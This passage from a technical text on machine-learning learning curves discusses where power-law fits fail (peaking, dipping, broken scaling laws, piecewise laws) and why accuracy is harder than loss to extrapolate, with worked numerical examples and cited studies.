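An exponent of 0.5 is also not a reliable standard for well-tuned networks, because fitted exponents differ between tasks even for the same network. A fitted value near 0.5 is not reassuring either, because the penalty in Hoiem and colleagues' estimator can produce it when the data provide little information about the exponent.

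A sudden departure from a network's own trend is a better warning, as it was for the language models of Hestness and colleagues. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the one learning rate whose curve failed the check at 200 billion tokens was far too low. But the failure appeared only after another 80 billion tokens, and a direct comparison of learning rates at 120 billion had already put the best rate for a similar model about eight times higher.

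## Curves that a power law with an offset does not fit

Some learning curves depart from a power law with an offset even when the network is well tuned. The slope of the power law, −ab·n^(−b−1), is always negative, so the error falls with every added example. The second derivative, ab(b+1)·n^(−b−2), is always positive, so the fall keeps slowing down. The power law is therefore monotone, meaning it never rises, and convex, meaning it never lies above a straight line between two of its points. Real learning curves can violate either condition.

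| Departure | What the error does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat start | Stays near random guessing, then begins to fall | The smallest training sets of Hestness and colleagues |
| Peaking | Falls, rises to a peak and falls again | Linear discriminant analysis |
| Dipping | Falls, then rises and never recovers | Nearest-centroid classifiers |
| Sudden improvement | Drops sharply at some training size | A transformer learning to add four-digit numbers |
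| Change of slope | Follows one power law, then another | Pretrained image networks with very few images |

A curve with a change of slope may not follow a single power law, even if it is monotone and convex. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that the usual formulas cannot fit a curve that starts flat because they have no inflection point, where a fall stops getting steeper and begins to level off.

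Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for drawing straight boundaries between classes, can have a peak in its learning curve because it inverts a matrix estimated from the training examples. When there are about as many examples as input features, the matrix is almost impossible to invert, and the calculation greatly magnifies noise. Adding more examples makes the calculation stable again. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) stresses that such behavior can persist in the average over all training sets, and that peaks can occur even when the method can represent the best possible model.

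A small peak can badly distort a forecast if it falls at a measured training-set size. In the running example, if a peak adds 1 percentage point to the error at 400 examples, the curve fitted to the errors at 100, 200 and 400 examples has an exponent of 0.90 and an offset of 17.4 percent. It fits all three points exactly, but its forecast for 1,600 examples is 18.4 percent instead of 15 percent.

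As an example of dipping, suppose one class lies close to 0 on a line, while half of the other lies at −1 and half at 1. A nearest-centroid classifier averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average. With one training example per class, the boundary falls near −0.5 or 0.5, so the classifier correctly labels all of the first class and half of the second. If the classes are equally common, the error is 25 percent. With unlimited data, both averages lie at 0, the boundary cuts the first class in half, and the error rises to 50 percent.

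### Testing the curves in LCDB 1.1

In 2021, Viering and Loog wrote that researchers had demonstrated such curves mostly in artificial or unrealistically simple settings, and that nobody knew what role they played in real problems. The first version of LCDB suggested a small role, since its creators found the large majority of curves well behaved. But they had compared only neighboring training sizes, which misses a gradual rise.

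Yan and colleagues built LCDB 1.1 to examine learning curves more closely. It covers 265 tabular data sets (tables with one row per example) and 28 learning algorithms with default settings. The training sizes start at 16 examples and increase by about 9 percent at each step, which makes them four times as dense as in the previous version.

To test whether a curve is monotone, they find the largest rise in average error between any smaller size and any larger one. They then use a paired t-test on the 25 random splits to check whether chance could explain the rise. The largest of many rises will often look significant by chance, so they divide the usual 5 percent threshold by the number of pairs. A curve from 16 to 2,048 examples has 57 sizes and 1,596 pairs, so the p-value must be below 0.00003.

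The convexity test uses three sizes at a time. In the running example, a straight line from 30 percent at 100 examples to 20 percent at 400 passes through 26.7 percent at 200. The actual error at 200 is 24.1 percent, which is below the line, as convexity requires. Yan and colleagues look for the point furthest above such a line and divide the threshold by the number of triples, which is 29,260 for 57 sizes.

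On 72 carefully selected data sets, without rescaling the inputs, 11.1 percent of the curves were significantly non-monotone and 10.3 percent significantly non-convex. In total, 14.3 percent had at least one of these violations, compared with 8.1 percent in the old database. Peaking occurred in 4.4 percent and dipping in 7.1 percent. The strict thresholds probably miss some violations.

A few algorithms produce most of the ill-behaved curves. The next table gives the share of ill-behaved curves across all 265 data sets, with the original inputs and with inputs standardized to the same mean and spread.

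| Algorithm | Original inputs | Standardized inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, sigmoid version | 58.1% | 42.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% | 16.6% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, is the model most relevant to deep learning. Many of the peaks in its learning curves occurred at the same training sizes on different data sets. Yan and colleagues traced them to the software, which trains on small batches and puts any leftover examples in the last one. With batches of 200, a training set of 401 examples leaves a final batch of one, which can disrupt training. Standardizing the inputs removed these peaks and also the sudden improvements that Yan and colleagues had picked out by hand.

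Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law and found that the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones, and also more than ten times as large for non-convex curves as for convex ones. They measured this error on the points used in the fit, not at larger sizes.

They also tested successive halving, with a larger training set in each round, on five algorithms whose curves rarely cross and five whose curves often do. In the first group, it almost always found the best algorithm or the runner-up. In the second, when it started at 16 examples, it missed both in about 80 percent of cases. A random pick from five would miss both only 60 percent of the time, so the early results were misleading. Starting at 59 examples narrowed the gap between the groups. Yan and colleagues chose the groups by how often their curves cross, so 80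 percent is not a typical failure rate.

### From tabular data to large networks

We can infer little about large, tuned networks from the figure of 27.9 percent. On the 72 selected data sets, standardizing the inputs reduced the number of ill-behaved perceptron curves from 21 (29.2 percent) to 5 (6.9 percent), and almost everyone who trains a network standardizes its inputs. Yan and colleagues tuned no hyperparameters, and they leave open whether the bad behavior would persist after tuning.

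But large networks can have ill-behaved curves too. Mohr and van Rijn report that researchers have observed such curves especially in deep learning, where peaking is known as double descent. The peak tends to occur where a network can barely fit its training set. A language model trained on each text only once is usually far from that point, but a network trained on a small data set for many passes may go through it as the data set grows.

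Most published learning curves of deep networks show no peaks, but this is weak evidence that peaks are absent, because the curves have few points. If each training size is double the last, a narrow peak can easily fall between two of them. It then doesn't affect the fit, but a team may still choose a final training size at the peak.

### A formula for very small samples

A change of slope is a more common problem for pretrained image networks. *A meta learning approach to predicting performance and data requirements* (Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) studied networks fine-tuned on as few as one to five images per category. On a log-log plot, the error first followed a curve and later a straight line. In many cases, a power law fitted to the curved part falls too slowly, so it greatly overestimates how much data is needed to reach a target error.

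Their piecewise power law has two parts:

log e = θ₁ + θ₂·log n + θ₃·(log n)² up to a training size N

log e = θ₄ + θ₅·log n beyond N

The two parts must meet at N with the same slope, which fixes θ₄ and θ₅ and leaves four unknowns, including N. If all the measurements lie below N, they do not determine it. For example, if the errors at 1, 2 and 4 images per category are 80, 72 and 58.3 percent, the curved part fits them exactly, whatever N is. But the forecast for 64 images is 20 percent if N is 4, 14 percent if N is 8 and 11 percent if N is 16, because the curve keeps getting steeper until N.

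Jain and colleagues therefore used other data sets to choose N. They fitted the formula to many complete learning curves, recorded which N gave the best forecasts, and trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict N from the first five points and the number of categories. When they tested the method on a data set, they left that data set out of the training.

| Average error at larger sizes, in points | Power law | Piecewise, predicted N | Piecewise, best N |
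|---|---|---|---|
| 16 classification data sets | 9.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 10 object-detection data sets | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The results in the last column cannot be achieved in practice, because finding the best N requires the larger training sets. Results also vary between data sets. The error fell from 26.4 to 17.3 points on photographs of car models, which is still far too large for planning, and rose from 2.6 to 4.0 on a bird data set.

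The piecewise law could still greatly overestimate data needs. For one collection of aircraft photographs, its estimate was about 70 times the amount required to reach the target. Jain and colleagues limit such errors by stopping each round of collection where the forecast becomes too uncertain, then measuring and fitting again. With up to five rounds, they collected about twice the necessary amount. The law also has no offset, because omitting it rarely hurt with so few images. Its forecasts will therefore become too optimistic where the true curve levels off. None of the 26 data sets was large enough to show this, and none showed double descent.

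### Power laws with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more general formula, adapted from astrophysics. With one change of slope, or break, it is

e(n) = c + a·n^(−b)·(1 + (n/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f)

Here d is the training size at which the break occurs, f sets how gradual it is, and g is the change in the exponent. When n is much smaller than d, the last factor is close to 1 and the formula is the usual power law with an offset. When n is much larger than d, the factor is close to (n/d)^(−g), so the exponent becomes b + g. If g is negative and its absolute value is larger than b, the error rises after the break. A second break can make the error fall again, which produces a peak. A curve that starts flat has b = 0. Each break adds a factor with three parameters, so a curve with one break has six parameters and a curve with two has nine.

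Caballero and colleagues tested extrapolation on the image and language curves that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had collected. The broken law gave the best forecast on 69 percent of the image tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 percent for the next best formula. Its improvement over a power law with an offset was sometimes very large. For one big ResNet tested on ImageNet, the extrapolation loss fell from 0.127 to 0.007. But in one test on Caltech-101 the loss rose from 0.083 to 0.193. These curves have many points, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a few points may not be enough to fit their formula.

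*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), a successor to their earlier work, combines model size, data, training steps and hyperparameters in one formula, which reduces to a broken power law when all inputs but one stay fixed. To keep the predicted error below e₀, the error of random guessing, the formula replaces a predicted error x with 1/(1/x + 1/e₀), which is close to x when x is small and close to e₀ when x is large. A learning rate can be too low or too high, so the formula adds a rising power law to a falling one, which produces a minimum.

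The unified law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the original Chinchilla runs, its extrapolation loss was 0.004, compared with 0.017 for the Chinchilla law. Caballero and colleagues also tested three simplified versions that can in principle approximate the same curves. These usually did worse, so the advantage comes partly from how the law combines its inputs, not only from its flexibility. However, the margins over the best of these versions were often small.

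### A bend beyond the last measurement

A flexible formula can fit a bend in the learning curve only if the measurements include it. Suppose the running example has a sharp break, with f = 0.2, at 1,600 examples, after which the exponent either doubles to 1 or drops to zero.

| Training size n | No break | Steeper after the break | Flat after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
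| 1,600 | 15 | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| 6,400 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 15.0 |
| 25,600 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 15.0 |

At 400 examples, either break changes the error by 0.001 points. The noise is 0.43 points per run, so a team would have to average nearly 200,000 runs to reduce it to that level. The broken law can describe all three columns, but measurements up to 400 examples don't show which one is correct.

Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using 144 to 1,008 examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 examples. Their formula forecast the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included sizes up to at least 720, so it extrapolated by a factor of at most 1.4. When they replaced the measurements with noise-free values from the fitted curve, they still needed sizes up to 415, where the break begins to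 show. They conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

The 2026 law has the same limit. Caballero and colleagues trained a network to tell whether the number of ones in four hidden positions of a 40-digit binary string was odd or even. The network made no visible progress for the first few hundred steps and then improved. The law forecast this behavior accurately only when some of the fitted points were close enough to each break.

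If a break lies well below the largest measured size, the points before it may not help predict the curve after it. Caballero and colleagues suggest dropping those points and using a simpler formula. To choose the number of breaks, or where to start the fit, they hold out the largest few sizes and keep the version that best predicts the results there. This is hardly practical for a team with four points, since it would have only two or three left to fit six parameters.

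### Two formulas that agree within the data

Two formulas can also separate without any break. In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared two that researchers use for reinforcement learning, in which a language model tries to solve problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Both describe the score R as a function of compute C:

log-linear: R = R₀ + B·log(C/C₀)

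log-sigmoid: R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

The log-linear score rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute, without limit. The log-sigmoid score rises along an S-shaped curve to a ceiling A. Each formula has its own constants R₀ and B.

Suppose a log-sigmoid score has a lower limit of 40, a ceiling of 60 and B = 1, and reaches 50 at 100 units of compute. A log-linear curve with the same score and slope at that point stays within 0.2 points of it from 50 to 200 units. At 400 units the log-sigmoid gives 56.0 and the log-linear curve 56.9, and at 1,600 they give 58.8 and 63.9. Cheng and colleagues proved a general version of this under simplified assumptions about learning, showing that both formulas approximate the true score with an error that shrinks with the square of the range covered. A good fit over a short range is therefore not evidence for one formula over the other.

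The researchers trained two versions of a 14-billion-weight model, one on mathematics problems and one on the same problems plus programming tasks. Both formulas fitted the scores up to step 200 with an average R² above 0.99, and on many tests the two fits were nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then extended both runs to step 350, for a total of nearly twice the compute used in the fit. The mathematics run stayed close to the log-linear forecast, but the mixed run leveled off, and the log-linear formula increasingly overestimated its average score.

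These are training curves from only two runs, so they do not show which formula is usually right. Neither run's early scores were enough to choose between the formulas, even though the runs shared the same model, method and most of the training data. A team in this position can report both forecasts and use the gap between them as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### Why accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss

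A language model's loss often follows a smooth curve while its accuracy on a particular task does not, partly because accuracy can depend on many predictions being right at once. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−loss). The accuracy is then e^(−10·loss), so if the loss is 10·n^(−0.5), the accuracy is e^(−100·n^(−0.5)).

| Training size n | Loss | Accuracy |
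|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.005% |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 6,400 | 0.125 | 29% |
| 25,600 | 0.063 | 54% |

The loss is an exact power law throughout. The accuracy stays near zero for the first two sizes and then climbs quickly, with an inflection point that a power law cannot have. Measuring accuracy on a few hundred questions at 100 and 400 examples would give almost no information about the later rise.

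Accuracy is also noisy. On a test with 500 questions, an accuracy of 50 percent has a standard error of 2.2 points, whereas a loss can be averaged over millions of tokens. The task may also differ from the training data. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, forecasts were reliable for mathematics, which both models had trained on, and less reliable for programming and planning. Scores on single tests were also less stable than the average across tests.

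The usual remedy is to forecast the loss first and then convert it to accuracy with an S-shaped logistic function, fitted separately for each task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in this method. Two models can have the same average loss over all tokens but be good at different things. Also, no single formula suits every task, because accuracy improves steadily on some, levels off on others and gets worse on a few.

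Hu and colleagues replaced the formula with NeuNeu, a neural network with 19.5 million weights. It takes the accuracies measured so far in a training run, the compute between measurements, and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 pieces of text, and it predicts a range of likely accuracies at a later point. They trained it on 144 runs from *DataDecide*, each scored on 66 tasks, and tested it on other runs after giving it the first fifth of each.

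| | Logistic function | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in accuracy, in points | 3.56 | 1.99 |
| Better of two runs identified | 63.7% | 76.6% |

The logistic function and the broken law both did worse than NeuNeu, even though Hu and colleagues gave them the true later loss, which a real forecast would lack. Both formulas' errors were about four times as large on models from other families as on new runs of familiar models. NeuNeu's 80 percent ranges contained 77.6 percent of the outcomes, and it did well on tasks it was not trained on.

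About 90 percent of the improvement remained when Hu and colleagues removed the text probabilities and left only the earlier accuracies. Most of the gain therefore comes from the run's own history, which the logistic function does not use. Hu and colleagues did not test a ranking by the last observed accuracy, an important omission because this simple rule also uses the run's history, and fitted formulas often failed to beat it for classifiers.

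NeuNeu forecasts training curves rather than learning curves, and only for tasks with a fixed set of answers. A similar network for learning curves would need thousands of example curves from related models and data sets, and those curves do not exist for a new architecture or an unusual kind of data.
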